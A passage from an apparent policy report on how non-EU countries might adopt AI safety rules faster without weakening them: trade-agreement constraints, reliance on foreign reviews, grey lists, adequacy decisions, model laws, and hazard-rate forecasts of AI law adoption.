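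Article 28 can also become stricter without a new negotiation. If both countries later promise in other treaties not to demand access to algorithms expressed in source code, Article 28's ban automatically extends to those algorithms. A safety ministry might learn of the change only after trade negotiators have agreed to it.

Evaluators can learn a great deal about a model without its code by giving it tasks and studying the answers. They may need more than this to check how a developer trained the model or whether its safeguards can be removed. Kushe and Mugdha point out that current digital trade chapters do not deal with model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), safety documents or audits. They want future agreements to state that regulators can obtain audit logs and summaries of how high-risk systems behave.

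Source-code bans may also bring little commercial benefit. Sisto and van der Marel counted them among intellectual property provisions, which as a group had no significant effect on trade, whether binding or not. The group also covers trade secrets and other matters, so this is only a hint about source-code bans, but it weakens the case for accepting a limit on safety checks in return for more trade.

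Bans on data localisation (requirements to keep data or computers inside a country) raise a similar problem. A regulator might want AI companies to store incident records locally, where inspectors can reach them. Most of the recent Asia-Pacific agreements allow such a requirement for a legitimate public purpose. The US agreements with Mexico and Canada, and with Japan, ban it without that exception, according to Li and Tanita. Vietnam is a CPTPP member, so its trade commitments may have contributed to its decision to drop data localisation from its draft AI law.

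Li and Tanita report that the United States withdrew its support at the WTO for free data flows and for bans on localisation and source-code reviews. In July 2024, governments negotiating on electronic commerce there settled a text that, according to Azevedo, leaves out source code and data flows because they were too hard to agree on. Bilateral and regional agreements therefore remain the main source of these rules.

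### From first talks to entry into force

A trade agreement can go from scoping to entry into force in 14 months. Australia and Singapore announced on 13 October 2019 that they were scoping a digital economy agreement, signed it on 6 August 2020 and brought it into force on 8 December 2020, according to DFAT's *Australia and Singapore Digital Economy Agreement*. They had a head start because they were replacing one chapter of an existing free trade agreement and already shared the CPTPP's digital rules.

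China and Mauritius took longer than Australia and Singapore. They signed their agreement in 2019 and it took effect in 2021, more than 12 months later. If they had negotiated as fast as Australia and Singapore, the whole process would have taken at least 22 months. It probably took longer, because a full free trade agreement usually takes more time to negotiate than a single chapter.

The fastest of these treaties, between Australia and Singapore, took as long as the period between the EU publishing its AI law and Japan's AI law coming into force. But the treaty contained only a promise to cooperate.

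### Arguments for and against

Kushe and Mugdha argue that trade agreements are the only workable route to common AI rules for now. A single member can block new agreements at the WTO, and the United States, the EU and China disagree too much for a global treaty. They propose that future agreements define terms such as "high-risk AI system", set dates when voluntary commitments become binding, create a joint committee to update the technical details, and require the parties to tell one another about AI safety incidents. That last requirement could help countries whose governments do not receive the reports that developers send to Brussels.

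Critics fear that trade commitments will restrict what legislators can do. *The EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement* (2025), a study commissioned by a member of the European Parliament, criticizes the lack of any assessment of how digital trade agreements might affect the AI Act or the need for future laws. This gap does not show that the agreement is harmful, but it meant that legislators had to consider the agreement without an official answer to that question. The Parliament adopted a resolution on the agreement's conclusion on 13 November 2025. The European Parliament (2026) has since adopted a wider text on AI and trade, which stresses the WTO's importance for the use of AI in international trade.

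The critics' best evidence is that all eight agreements in which Li and Tanita compared data rules have binding provisions on data flows and localisation, while none of the five AI clauses is binding. Not every binding rule has an enforcement procedure. DEPA's parties, for example, excluded its rules on data flows and computing facilities from dispute settlement. Still, a government that fully complies with its commitments will give up some regulatory powers without taking on any safety duties.

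Countries that join a trade agreement later have less influence over its terms. In 2024 the UK joined the CPTPP and South Korea joined DEPA, and both are bound by texts that others had negotiated. Khorana and Mahate warn that latecomers can be locked into terms they lack the power to change. They think it is rational for some countries to build their own rules and capacity before making binding promises abroad. Roughly three-quarters of the world's countries are outside the agreements they studied.

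Better drafting could answer part of this objection. Article 25 of the Australia–Singapore agreement stops either country from requiring banks to keep their computers on its territory, but only if financial regulators have "immediate, direct, complete and ongoing access" to the information. Article 31 gives AI regulators no similar right of access.

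## What shortens the delay without weakening the rule

AI clauses in trade agreements have so far produced cooperation but very little law. Other fields have tried more direct methods: regulators share finished reviews, international bodies name countries that fall short, and countries with large markets reward those that meet a standard. Some organisations let outsiders take part before the text is final, or supply a draft that a ministry can adopt with few changes. A method helps AI safety only if it shortens the delay without weakening the rule, and most of the research measures only one of these effects.

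### Reusing another regulator's review

A medicine needs separate approval in almost every country where it is sold, and a small regulator may have only a few people who can judge the evidence. *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* studied products that the World Health Organization (WHO) had prequalified, meaning it had checked their quality, safety and efficacy itself. Four to seven years typically passed between a product's first submission to any regulator and its registration in the last of 20 sub-Saharan African countries.

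In 2013 WHO began a collaborative registration procedure that lets national regulators reuse its review:

1. The manufacturer submits the same dossier that WHO approved, with minor local changes such as labelling.
2. WHO gives named officials at the national regulator its assessment and inspection reports through a secure website, under a confidentiality agreement.
3. The regulator decides within 90 days of getting access, and tells WHO and the manufacturer within another 30.

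Taking part in a joint assessment procedure is voluntary, and a regulator that does so can still refuse the product. But it does not have to repeat the full assessment or inspect the factory, as *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* explains.

| | Usual wait | Wait with a reused review |
|---|---|---|
| WHO procedure | Median of 1–2 years in sub-Saharan Africa | Under 90 days for 59 of 123 registrations in 2017, over 120 days for 41 |
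| Lenacapavir, an HIV prevention drug, 2025 | Not reported | 12 working days in Zambia, 18 in Zimbabwe |
| New use of a lung cancer drug, 2024–2025 | Average of 12 months | Average of 7.7 months |

The first row comes from an outside assessment that WHO published in June 2019. About half the registrations took longer than the promised 90 days, but most still took far less time than before. Results varied widely by country, from one that decided on all 15 of its products in time to another that never took less than 120 days. The assessment attributed the delays to a lack of staff and skills and, in some places, to obstructive national rules. Use has kept growing, and WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026), which is also the source for the lenacapavir times, reports 198 new registrations in 2025 and 1,712 in total.

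AstraZeneca invited 21 regulators to rely on the European Medicines Agency's review of a new use for a cancer drug, and 13 joined. *Accelerating Global Access for Indication Extension Through Regulatory Reliance Pilot* (Litsiou, Snow and colleagues, 2026) reports averages for all 13, but two of them had not yet approved the new use. In the paper's country list, the other 11 took an average of 6.8 months instead of the usual 10.5, about a third less. All six authors work for AstraZeneca. Six regulators that received the European report without formally joining also beat their usual times, and Oman took one week instead of eight months. Either reading the report was enough to speed up approval, or the official "standard" times overstate how long approval normally takes.

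These figures measure only speed, not depth. For a medicine, depth would mean that the relying regulator catches the same problems as the original regulator and keeps monitoring the product after approval. Seven of the 13 regulators in the pilot approved the new use without asking any questions. They may have had good reason to trust the original review, or they may have approved the use without proper scrutiny, and approval times don't show which. In interviews for the 2019 assessment, national regulators reported that WHO's training linked to the procedure helped their staff ask applicants more targeted questions, which hints at greater depth.

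### What an AI version would look like

A country could let developers meet a testing duty by submitting an evaluation report from a foreign body it trusts, such as the EU's AI Office or the UK's AI Security Institute. This would help when a ministry is deciding which duties to put in its law. It would seldom speed up a release, because AI models, unlike medicines, rarely need government approval first. Vietnam dropped its draft duties on general-purpose models, and a country with few testers has good reason to do the same. Accepting foreign reports would let such a country keep a testing duty without staffing a laboratory.

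The local product must be the same as the reviewed one. Litsiou and colleagues treat this as essential, and every regulator in their pilot received the same clinical data. An AI developer can change a model's safeguards or replace the model several times a year. Vaccine makers also often change their products after approval, and some told WHO's assessors that they avoided the procedure because it handled such changes badly. An AI scheme would need a rule for updates from the start, for example that a report lapses when the developer releases a new version or removes a safeguard. It would also need local tests for harms that depend on language.

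A country needs an authority that can receive a foreign evaluator's report. At the time of the 2019 assessment, WHO could not offer its procedure for diagnostic tests, partly because many countries did not regulate medical devices and so had no authority to work with. Many governments similarly have no authority for AI. They also lack an agreed list of foreign evaluators to trust. WHO keeps such a list for medicines, with 41 authorities in 38 countries, and added Indonesia in 2025.

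Regulators can also misuse reliance. Some began to require WHO approval for products that WHO does not review, which delayed vaccines or kept them off the market, as in Cambodia. Others required WHO approval and then repeated the assessment anyway. A country that required a foreign evaluation report from every AI company would shut out its own small developers, because no foreign institute would have tested their products.

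Some regulators refused to join AstraZeneca's pilot because their laws gave them no way to rely on another regulator's assessment, and others had to send each application to a local clinical commission. Governments drafting AI laws can avoid these problems with a single clause that lets the regulator consider foreign findings but still make the final decision.

### Naming countries that fall short

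The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created, publishes 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing. In April 2022 it had 39 members, but 206 jurisdictions had committed to its rules, so most were applying standards on which they had no direct vote. Teams of evaluators visit each country and rate both its laws and how well they work. FATF places countries with serious gaps on a public "grey list" if they agree to fix them, and on a "black list" if they do not cooperate.

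The grey list imposes no formal restrictions, so its force comes from banks. Julia Morse argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that international banks moved resources away from listed countries, which significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. According to the bookseller Woodslane's summary of her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, banks in the listed country lose business abroad and lobby their own government for new laws.

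Researchers have disagreed about whether grey-listing costs a country money. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, attribute this partly to annual data, which don't show what happens around the date of a listing, and partly to banks that pull back before the announcement. Using quarterly and other more frequent data, they found that grey-listing cut banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. A country with a yearly GDP of $100 billion would lose between $325 million and $650 million a quarter. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after leaving the list. Poorer and more trade-dependent economies bore most of the loss.

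Anti-money-laundering laws have spread quickly. FATF (2022) found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations in April 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but this figure does not measure how thoroughly countries apply them.

| | Countries with adequate laws | Countries where the system works well |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing who really owns a company | 52% | 9% |
| Supervising banks and other firms | Not given | 10% |
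| Preventing abuse in the private sector | Not given | 3% |

FATF criticised a "tick box" approach, in which governments pass laws without looking at results. The gap between countries' ratings for laws and for effectiveness is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because FATF updates the ratings for laws after each follow-up report but keeps the effectiveness ratings from the original visit. A country that passed a law in 2017 and enforced it well from 2020 could therefore have a good rating for the law and a poor one for effectiveness. Still, old ratings alone can't explain a gap of more than 40 points on company ownership. FATF's latest round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, puts more weight on whether the laws work.

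FATF's evaluators check both laws and their enforcement, but inspection alone does not ensure that countries enforce their laws. A legislature can pass a law in one session to get off the list, while training investigators and winning convictions takes years. Lagarda and Verastegui stress that their results concern financial flows and do not show that listing reduces crime.

A list of AI developers that have not published test results would work better than a list of countries, because it would put pressure on the companies that control the models. The strongest models come from a few countries that are unlikely to respond to being listed. FATF's list of countries with weak money-laundering controls hurts poorer states, and under a similar list for AI, those states could pass a testing law that nobody enforces, as many have done with money laundering. A list of developers would work only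 if large customers, such as banks and governments, bought less from the companies on it.

### Rewarding countries that pass a check

The EU's adequacy decisions on privacy law make it easier for data to flow to countries that obtain them, without penalizing countries that do not apply.

Brazil is the most recent case. According to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, the European Commission opened the formal procedure to recognise Brazil's data protection rules on 5 September 2025, adopted its decision on 26 January 2026 and brought it into force two days later. Brazil recognised the EU's rules in return. *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* (Kanstinger, 2026) reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, had highlighted how closely Brazil's framework matches the GDPR.

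The formal procedure took less than five months, but Brazil had passed its GDPR-style law in August 2018, more than seven years before the decision.

| | What the country did first | Decision | Months after the GDPR began to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Accepted extra rules for data from Europe | January 2019 | 8 |
| South Korea | Made its data protection commission independent | December 2021 | 43 |
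| Brazil | Passed a law close to the GDPR and set up a regulator | January 2026 | 92 |

These lags measure the time to EU recognition rather than to legislation, since all three countries had privacy laws well before the EU's decisions. We can't tell from three successes how much sooner a country legislates when offered a reward. The hope of recognition may lead more countries to legislate than the EU ever recognises, since India, Kenya and South Africa had GDPR-style laws but still no decision when ITIF counted.

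The case is stronger on depth. The Commission examines a country's law and its regulator's powers before granting an adequacy decision, and it will review Brazil's decision after four years. The review gives Brazil a reason to keep enforcing its law, whereas a country that has left FATF's grey list has already received its reward. The incentive is limited, though, because MediaLaws' *Brazil and EU mutual adequacy decisions* points out that companies could already transfer data under contractual clauses and standards. A decision makes transfers simpler and cheaper, but companies can still send data to a country without one.

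Under the EU's AI Act, a testing body in a non-EU country can certify high-risk AI systems for the European market if that country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Act's requirements. This would reward a country for building competent testers, which many lack, and let its companies get European certification at home. The provision covers only high-risk uses, so it would not address the dangerous abilities of general-purpose models.

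Even without a treaty, buyers can reward suppliers that meet safety requirements. Large health funds and UN agencies buy medicines that WHO has prequalified, which is one reason manufacturers agree to its checks. If development banks and aid agencies bought only AI systems with an outside safety evaluation, suppliers would have a reason to get one before any national law required it. The requirement would cover only the systems those agencies buy, and governments would still have no power to investigate the rest.

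### A seat before the text is final

Bodies that write rules often let outsiders take part with fewer rights than members. The Council of Europe admits observers to its AI committee. The Basel Committee discusses its work with bank supervisors from outside its membership through its Consultative Group. ISO encourages "twinning", in which an experienced standards body helps one from a developing country take part in a committee such as SC 42. Organisers hope that officials who have followed the drafting of a text will understand it, trust it and adopt it sooner.

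Adoption dates give little support to the hope that countries adopt rules sooner when they help write them. The Latin American countries that negotiated the Council of Europe's AI convention were slow to sign it, members of the Basel Committee missed their own deadlines, and Japan issued SC 42's management standard only slightly sooner than Colombia and Slovenia did. No study appears to have compared supervisors in the Basel Consultative Group with those outside it.

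Helping to write a rule may do more for how well a country applies it than for how soon it adopts it. FATF found that over 80 per cent of its members understood their money-laundering risks well and acted on them, against 19 per cent of the countries that belong only to its regional bodies. But FATF chooses members with large economies and important financial sectors, which would probably do better even if they had never joined, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of membership.

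An organisation with too few funded places could cheaply test whether those places lead countries to adopt a standard sooner and more fully. It could draw lots among equally qualified applicants, then compare adoption in the winners' and losers' countries. Each group would be small, so the organisation would have to pool results from several standards over several years.

The kind of place matters as well. A delegate who attends one plenary meeting a year learns little, and even India's committee on SC 42 standards has trouble getting experts to contribute. WHO offers more practical experience. In 2025, ten assessors from a pool set up for the African Medicines Agency worked on WHO's prequalification reviews, and three more assessors and inspectors from the regions held fellowships there. People who have helped to write such reviews should find it easier to rely on them later. An AI equivalent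 would place officials from non-drafting states in an evaluation institute for several months. This would take up some of the institute's staff time and leave the home ministry without a scarce expert during the placement.

### Ready-made texts

A model law is a complete draft that any legislature can adopt or amend. The UN's trade law commission published one on electronic commerce in 1996, and by its count more than 80 states now have laws based on it or influenced by it. The count does not show how closely each law follows the model, or how long those states would have taken to write their own.

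The UN has no model law on AI safety. The commission's 2024 model law on automated contracting covers whether agreements made by software are valid, not whether the software is dangerous.

Regional bodies' templates for AI are policy documents, not draft statutes. The African Union adopted its strategy in July 2024, and Okolo and Raji describe it as non-binding guidance that lays the foundation for a binding instrument. The strategy groups risks differently from the EU, with separate headings for environmental harm and threats to African values. Thirteen African countries had an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025, but several of them, including Egypt and Mauritius, had published theirs years before the African Union did, so the count doesn't measure the template's effect.

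The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide on AI governance in 2024, aimed mainly at companies. It has no clauses that a ministry could copy into a law, so ministries that need them will look elsewhere. Vietnam's science minister named the EU, South Korea and Japan as the models for the country's AI law.

Africa's regional programmes for medicines show the benefits and limits of sharing rules without a shared authority. *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa* reports that officials in the East, West and southern African programmes named common requirements, information sharing and training as the main benefits. They also complained that some countries applied the submission requirements more strictly than others. The recommended remedies include a binding regional framework, which would take longer to negotiate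 than the common requirements did.

A regional template for AI rules could help most by supplying tested wording for the few clauses that are hard to write, such as the definition of a general-purpose model, the trigger for an incident report and the conditions for accepting a foreign evaluation. Each clause could come with a note on what a country loses by changing it. Ministries could then adapt the rest of the template without accidentally weakening the core requirements.

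### Staging the duties

Grace periods let a government pass a law before companies are ready to obey it. They shorten the time to enactment but lengthen the time until the duties apply, so they reduce the delay only when it is measured to enactment. South Korea, the quickest to enact a comprehensive AI law after the EU, gave companies a year to prepare. Grace periods are meant to make laws easier to pass, but one case cannot show that this one did.

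A rule can keep its full strength if its start dates hold. The EU postponed its high-risk AI requirements because the supporting standards were late, while Vietnam kept to its dates despite pressure from industry. A legislature can reduce the risk of delay by starting with the duties that do not depend on unfinished standards. Companies can report serious incidents as soon as an authority has an address to receive the reports. Documentation can follow, and outside testing can come last, when there are testers to do it. If all the duties share one start date, lobbyists can use any duty that is not ready as a reason to delay the rest.

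Another option is to lighten the rules for small firms, which bank regulators have the most experience doing. Zamil, of the Bank for International Settlements, draws on Hohl and colleagues' survey of jurisdictions outside the Basel Committee to show that regulators must decide which banks get lighter treatment, which standards to lighten, and how. Regulators can exempt a bank from a rule, simplify the rule or replace it with a domestic one.

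Regulators often pair an exemption from one requirement with a stricter version of another. Many exempt banks from the market risk charge but require total capital of 9 to 15 per cent of risk-weighted assets, above the Basel minimum of 8 per cent. With a 12 per cent minimum, a bank with $100 million of risk-weighted assets must hold $12 million, which is $4 million more than the Basel minimum. If the market risk charge would have added less than that, the simpler rule requires more capital.

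Zamil suggests, however, that these jurisdictions have been slow to adopt the newer standards on liquidity, leverage and large loans partly because tailoring the main capital rules takes time. He asks the standard-setters to publish guidance on simplified versions, so that small regulators don't each have to invent their own.

The same exchange could work for AI uses. A small clinic or lender could skip most of the paperwork if the law also banned the worst uses or required a human decision in every serious case. It would work less well for models, because a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. A firm with 20 employees can download a powerful open-weight model, remove its safeguards and offer it to the public. Exemptions based on what a system can do would be safer than ones based on headcount.

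### Whether speed is the right goal

All these methods help only if a country gains from adopting sooner. Critics can reply that almost nobody yet knows whether the leading AI rules work, since the EU could not enforce its duties on general-purpose models before August 2026. A legislature that waits can learn from others' mistakes and adapt the rule to its own courts, companies and risks. Adapting imported law this way tends to make it work better. A bad rule is also hard to remove once companies have paid to comply and officials have built careers around it.

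The objection is strong for rules whose effects depend on local conditions. An EU-style rule on hiring software depends on employers recruiting through formal applications and on rejected candidates having somewhere to complain. Where most people work informally, such a rule may take a ministry years of effort and protect few workers. The government would learn more from a trial in one sector than from a quick national law.

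The objection is weaker for dangers that are much the same everywhere. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can do so in Accra as well as in Berlin, so a local trial of the testing duty would add little beyond checks in local languages. Waiting is also risky here, because people start using new models long before most legislatures can act. Relying on foreign test results answers part of the objection too, because a country can accept a finding about a particular model without copying the foreign law.

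Governments can also limit the damage from a mistake by choosing rules that are easy to undo. A duty to send the regulator a copy of a report that the developer has already written costs little, and parliament can repeal it without making anyone's investment worthless. A licensing system is much harder to reverse. A fixed review date, like the one in the EU's decision on Brazil, ensures that somebody has to look at the evidence, although there will be little evidence to review without data on incidents and inspections.

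### The measures compared

The ratings below are judgements, because no study has tested these measures side by side.

| Measure | Effect on lag | Effect on depth | Evidence | Fit to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a foreign review | Large for product approvals; unmeasured for passing rules | Unmeasured | Good on speed, mostly before-and-after comparisons | Good for model testing, if developers and evaluators share full reports |
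| Public listing with inspections | Faster laws | Weak enforcement in most countries | Good on laws, disputed on financial cost | Poor for countries, better for developers |
| Market access after a check | Unclear; recognition took 8 to 92 months | Strong, because an outsider checks first | Few cases, all successes | Moderate, and only for high-risk uses |
| Seats and funded places | None visible | Possibly positive | Weak | Good, and fairly cheap |
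| Model laws and regional templates | Probably shorter drafting | Varies with each country's changes | Counts of adopters only | Good for small ministries, but no AI safety text exists yet |
| Grace periods | Earlier enactment, later duties | Kept if the dates hold | A handful of AI laws | Good |
| Lighter duties for small firms | Uncertain, since tailoring takes staff time | Can rise or fall | A survey of 100 banking regulators, with no test of results | Good for uses, poor for models |

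The measures with good evidence on speed have the least evidence on depth, or do badly on it, so a government would do better to combine several. For model testing, it could pass a short law that accepts foreign evaluation reports, start with incident reporting, and send two or three officials to work at the institute whose reports it plans to use. None of this requires a large regulator, but the foreign institute would have to share more than a public summary. WHO can share more because its procedure includes a confidentiality agreement, and AI evaluators would need a similar arrangement with developers before any country could rely on their reports.

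## Building a forecast

A ministry that plans to rely on foreign test reports, or a company deciding where it will need lawyers, has to estimate how many countries will have rules and by when. "Adopting AI safety rules" is too vague to forecast, because a country can pass an AI law that puts no duty on the companies that build the models. Three narrower events have dates that anyone can check:

- A general AI law: the legislature enacts a statute that covers AI across the economy, however light its duties.
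- A national version of ISO/IEC 42001: the national standards body issues the AI management standard under its own number.
- A developer duty: binding law requires companies that build the most capable general-purpose models to assess or reduce those models' risks.

The forecasts for the general law and the developer duty cover the 166 UN members that had no vote on the EU's AI Act. The forecast for the standard needs a looser criterion than having no vote, because every full ISO member could vote on the standard's late drafts. It covers ISO members that had no participating seat on SC 42 and are outside the European system that makes adoption compulsory.

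California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 imposes duties on frontier developers, as the EU's rules do, but bases them on "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". The EU's rules do not directly match these categories, according to a 2026 comparison that Schwab and colleagues summarise. A country that copied California's law would score badly for closeness to the EU's text but would still have a developer duty.

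### From counts to chances

Event-history analysis estimates how long an event takes to happen when it has not yet happened in many of the cases. Medical researchers use the same mathematics to study survival after treatment. Berry and Berry brought it into the study of policy diffusion in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (1990) to explain why some US states started lotteries before others.

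The method starts from the hazard rate, the chance that a country which has not yet adopted a rule adopts it in the next year:

h = adoptions ÷ country-years at risk

One country waiting for one year is one country-year. Suppose an observer watches ten countries without a law for three years. One adopts it after a year, another after three, and the other eight do not adopt it. The country-years at risk are 1 + 3 + (8 × 3) = 28, so the hazard is 2 ÷ 28, or about 7 per cent a year. The average wait among the two adopters is two years, which makes the rule appear to spread quickly because it leaves out the other eight countries. The hazard includes them, and they contribute 24 of the 28 country-years.

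A country with hazard h stays without the law for one year with probability 1 − h, and for t years with probability (1 − h)<sup>t</sup>. The chance that it adopts within t years is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − h)<sup>t</sup>

At an annual hazard of 3 per cent, a country's chance of adopting a requirement within ten years is 26 per cent. This is less than 30 per cent because the hazard applies each year only to countries that have not yet adopted. The median wait, by which half the countries have adopted, is ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − h) years, where h is the annual hazard. It is about 23 years at a hazard of 3 per cent and 6.6 years at 10 per cent.

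Some countries may never adopt the law. If a share s of the group never will, the chance that a country picked at random has adopted it by year t is (1 − s) × [1 − (1 − h)<sup>t</sup>]. With a hazard of 3 per cent and 30 per cent of countries never adopting, it takes 41 years for half the group to have the law, compared with 23 if every country eventually adopts. Early data cannot distinguish these cases. A group in which every country has a hazard of 1 per cent and a group in which half have 2 per cent and half have zero would both reach about 2.5 per cent adoption after two and a half years. After a century, the first would be at 63 per cent and the second at 43.

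### Adding income, trade and neighbours

Countries differ, so researchers usually let the hazard vary with each country's circumstances. The standard form works with odds, the chance of adopting divided by the chance of not adopting:

ln[h ÷ (1 − h)] = a + b₁(income) + b₂(trade ties) + b₃(neighbours that have adopted)

Each b measures how strongly a factor affects the odds of adoption. In a hypothetical country with an annual hazard of 2 per cent, high income might multiply the odds by 1.6, heavy trade with the EU by 1.5, and a neighbour's adoption by 2. Together they would multiply the odds by 4.8, raising the hazard to about 9 per cent and cutting the median wait from 34 years to about 7. The forecast must update the neighbour term every year, because each new law raises the hazard in neighbouring countries.

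Studies of other policies support terms like these. *A Discrete Time Hazard Model of Lottery Adoption* (Caudill, Ford and Mixon, 1995) found that a US state was more likely to start a lottery if a bordering state had one. *International Coercion and the Diffusion of Regulatory Data Protection* covers exclusive rights over the test data that drug makers give to regulators. It found that countries were more likely to adopt these rights if they had signed a trade agreement with the United States or applied to join the EU, and it found no support for learning or mimicry as explanations. That result is hard to apply to AI because American and European negotiators demanded those rights outright, whereas the AI clauses in trade agreements don't require legislation.

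There are too few AI laws to estimate any of these effects directly. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten adoptions for each term in the equation, and only five governments outside the EU are known to have enacted a general AI law. A forecaster would have to use estimates from privacy law or leave the effects out.

Leaving out the traits of a policy and its early adopters may weaken a forecast less than it seems. In *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law*, Connor and Clauset (2018) tested 40 traits of 170 American state policies, including their subject and the wealth, ideology and region of the first states to adopt them. The traits predicted whether a policy would become national with 57 per cent accuracy, compared with 52 per cent for always guessing "no". This is a little different from predicting how quickly requirements spread between countries,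 and Connor and Clauset allow that the traits may still help to predict whether a particular state adopts a policy.

Another problem is that hazards change over time. *Duration Dependence, Functional Form, and Corrected Standard Errors* reanalysed Berry and Berry's lottery data and pointed out that diffusion researchers had largely ignored both this and the dependence between neighbouring cases. The change can be large, as with privacy laws.

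### The hazard in the privacy record

Calculating hazards from the count of privacy laws requires knowing how many places could have passed one. Greenleaf's total of 172 includes some territories outside the UN, so the UN's 193 members are too few. He estimated that universal coverage was about eight years away at 5.4 new countries a year, which implies about 215 places. His 2023 figures show 162 places with laws and 36 with neither a law nor a bill, and according to Swift at least 20 more were considering one, which makes a similar total of at least 218.

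| Period | New countries with a law | Average number still without one | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 10 | 210 | 0.5% |
| 1980s | 10 | 200 | 0.5% |
| 1990s | 20 | 185 | 1.1% |
| 2000s | 40 | 155 | 2.6% |
| 2010s | 62 | 104 | 6.0% |
| 2020 to March 2025 | 30 | 58 | 10% |

The hazard rose about twentyfold in fifty years. It kept rising after 2020, even though fewer countries passed a first law each year, because the number of countries without one was falling faster. The early figures are somewhat too low because fewer states existed in the 1970s. The latest figure is sensitive to the number of places counted, and would be 13 per cent with 200 places instead of 215.

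These figures allow a test of the method. A forecaster at the end of 2019 who assumed that the 2010s' hazard of 6 per cent would continue would have predicted 164 countries for November 2025. Adding the 2010s' average of 6.2 new countries a year, which is close to what Greenleaf and Cottier did, gives 179. Greenleaf's actual count was 174. The first forecast was too low because the hazard kept rising, and the second was too high because it ignored how few countries were left. The test makes both forecasts look slightly more accurate than they would have been, since the figure of 215 comes from later data.

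### Choosing a reference class

For AI laws, the count starts on 12 July 2024, when the EU published its Act. By early December 2026, the 166 outsiders had spent a combined 393 or so country-years without a general AI law, and four of them (South Korea, Japan, Kazakhstan and Vietnam) had enacted one. Taiwan also has such a law but is not counted because it is not a UN member.

4 ÷ 393 ≈ 1.0% a year

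With only four adoptions, the record is consistent with true hazards from about 0.3 to 2.6 per cent. Counting any law missing from the list would raise the estimated rate.

The other obvious group is the eleven governments known to have started work on AI rules. Five enacted a law after a combined 67 months, and the other six had gone a combined 153 months without enacting one when last checked. That is five adoptions in about 18 country-years, or 0.27 per country-year. Because governments leave the group as they enact laws, this rate implies that each has about a 24 per cent chance of enacting one within a year.

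The table applies each hazard to the 162 UN members that had no vote on the Act and have no general AI law, except in the last row, which covers only the six governments with unfinished work.

| Reference class | Hazard per year | Median wait | New laws by end of 2028 | New laws by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy laws, 1970s | 0.5% | 138 years | 2 | 3 |
| AI laws so far, all outsiders | 1.0% | 69 years | 3 | 6 |
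| Privacy laws, 1970–2025 | 1.9% | 36 years | 6 | 12 |
| Privacy laws, 2010s | 6.0% | 11 years | 19 | 36 |
| Privacy laws since 2020 | 10% | 6.6 years | 31 | 56 |
| Governments already drafting AI rules | 24% | 2.5 years | 2–3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The choice of reference class moves the forecast for 2030 from 3 new laws to 56, far more than refining the formula could. Each class has a weakness. The 1970s rate predates wide concern about computerised records. The rate since 2020 covers the last holdouts in a fifty-year process, after Europe had spent decades rewarding countries that joined. Governments already drafting laws are more likely than others to pass them.

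A hazard of 2 per cent is a reasonable middle estimate for general AI laws. It is close to the average over the whole privacy record. It is higher than the rate for AI so far, but still consistent with the four adoptions observed. All four outsiders enacted their laws in 2025, and no others are known to have followed in 2026, when Brazil, the closest candidate, missed its vote. The large number of governments with drafts is therefore weak grounds for a higher estimate. The 1 per cent observed for AI so far is a sensible low case, and the 6 per cent observed for privacy laws in the 2010s is a sensible high case.

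National versions of ISO/IEC 42001 should come faster, but the data are worse. Three versions are confirmed among ISO members outside Europe and Japan, which would give a hazard below 1 per cent. Those three turned up in catalogues and law firms' notes, so the low figure reflects the limits of the search more than the spread of the standard. ISO 9000 is a better guide. It had certificate holders in 152 of 193 countries after about 16 years, which implies a hazard of about 9 per cent. Because a firm can get certified without a national edition, that rate measures a different event, so the low and high cases below use 0.5 and 1.5 times the rate.

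| | End of 2028 | | | End of 2030 | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Low | Middle | High | Low | Middle | High |
| General AI law: number of the 166 outsiders | 7 | 10 | 23 | 10 | 17 | 40 |
| National version of ISO/IEC 42001: chance for a country without one | 9% | 17% | 25% | 17% | 31% | 44% |
| Developer duty: number of the 166 outsiders | 1 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 12 |

The counts include South Korea's developer duty and the four countries that already have a general law. The low and high cases are judgements about which past record fits, not the limits of a statistical interval.

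### Forecasting depth as well as date

The figures for the developer duty come from multiplying two chances:

P(developer duty) = P(general law) × P(duty survives, given a law)

Of the five general AI laws outside the EU, only South Korea's puts a specific duty on developers of the most capable models, so the second chance is about 20 per cent. In the middle case, about 12.6 more outsiders pass a general law by the end of 2030. A fifth of those is 2.5, and adding South Korea gives 3.5. The low and high cases use 10 and 30 per cent. (Schwab and colleagues' finding that 22 per cent of provisions are binding is close to the middle figure, but it counts provisions in twenty jurisdictions, not laws that kept a particular duty.)

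The same multiplication works for other duties. At least two of the five laws, Japan's and Taiwan's, lack strict duties, so at most three in five have them. If that share holds, at most about ten of the 17 general laws in the middle case for 2030 would impose strict duties.

A stricter target for the forecast is a duty on developers to evaluate their models, which no outside country is known to have imposed. The adoption rate could still be above zero. When an event has not occurred in n country-years, statisticians often take 3 ÷ n as the upper limit on its annual rate, at 95 per cent confidence. Here that limit is about 0.75 per cent a year, or at most about five countries by the end of 2030. The real uncertainty is larger, because researchers have searched only some of the 166 countries closely, and a single political decision in Washington or Brussels could affect all of them at once.

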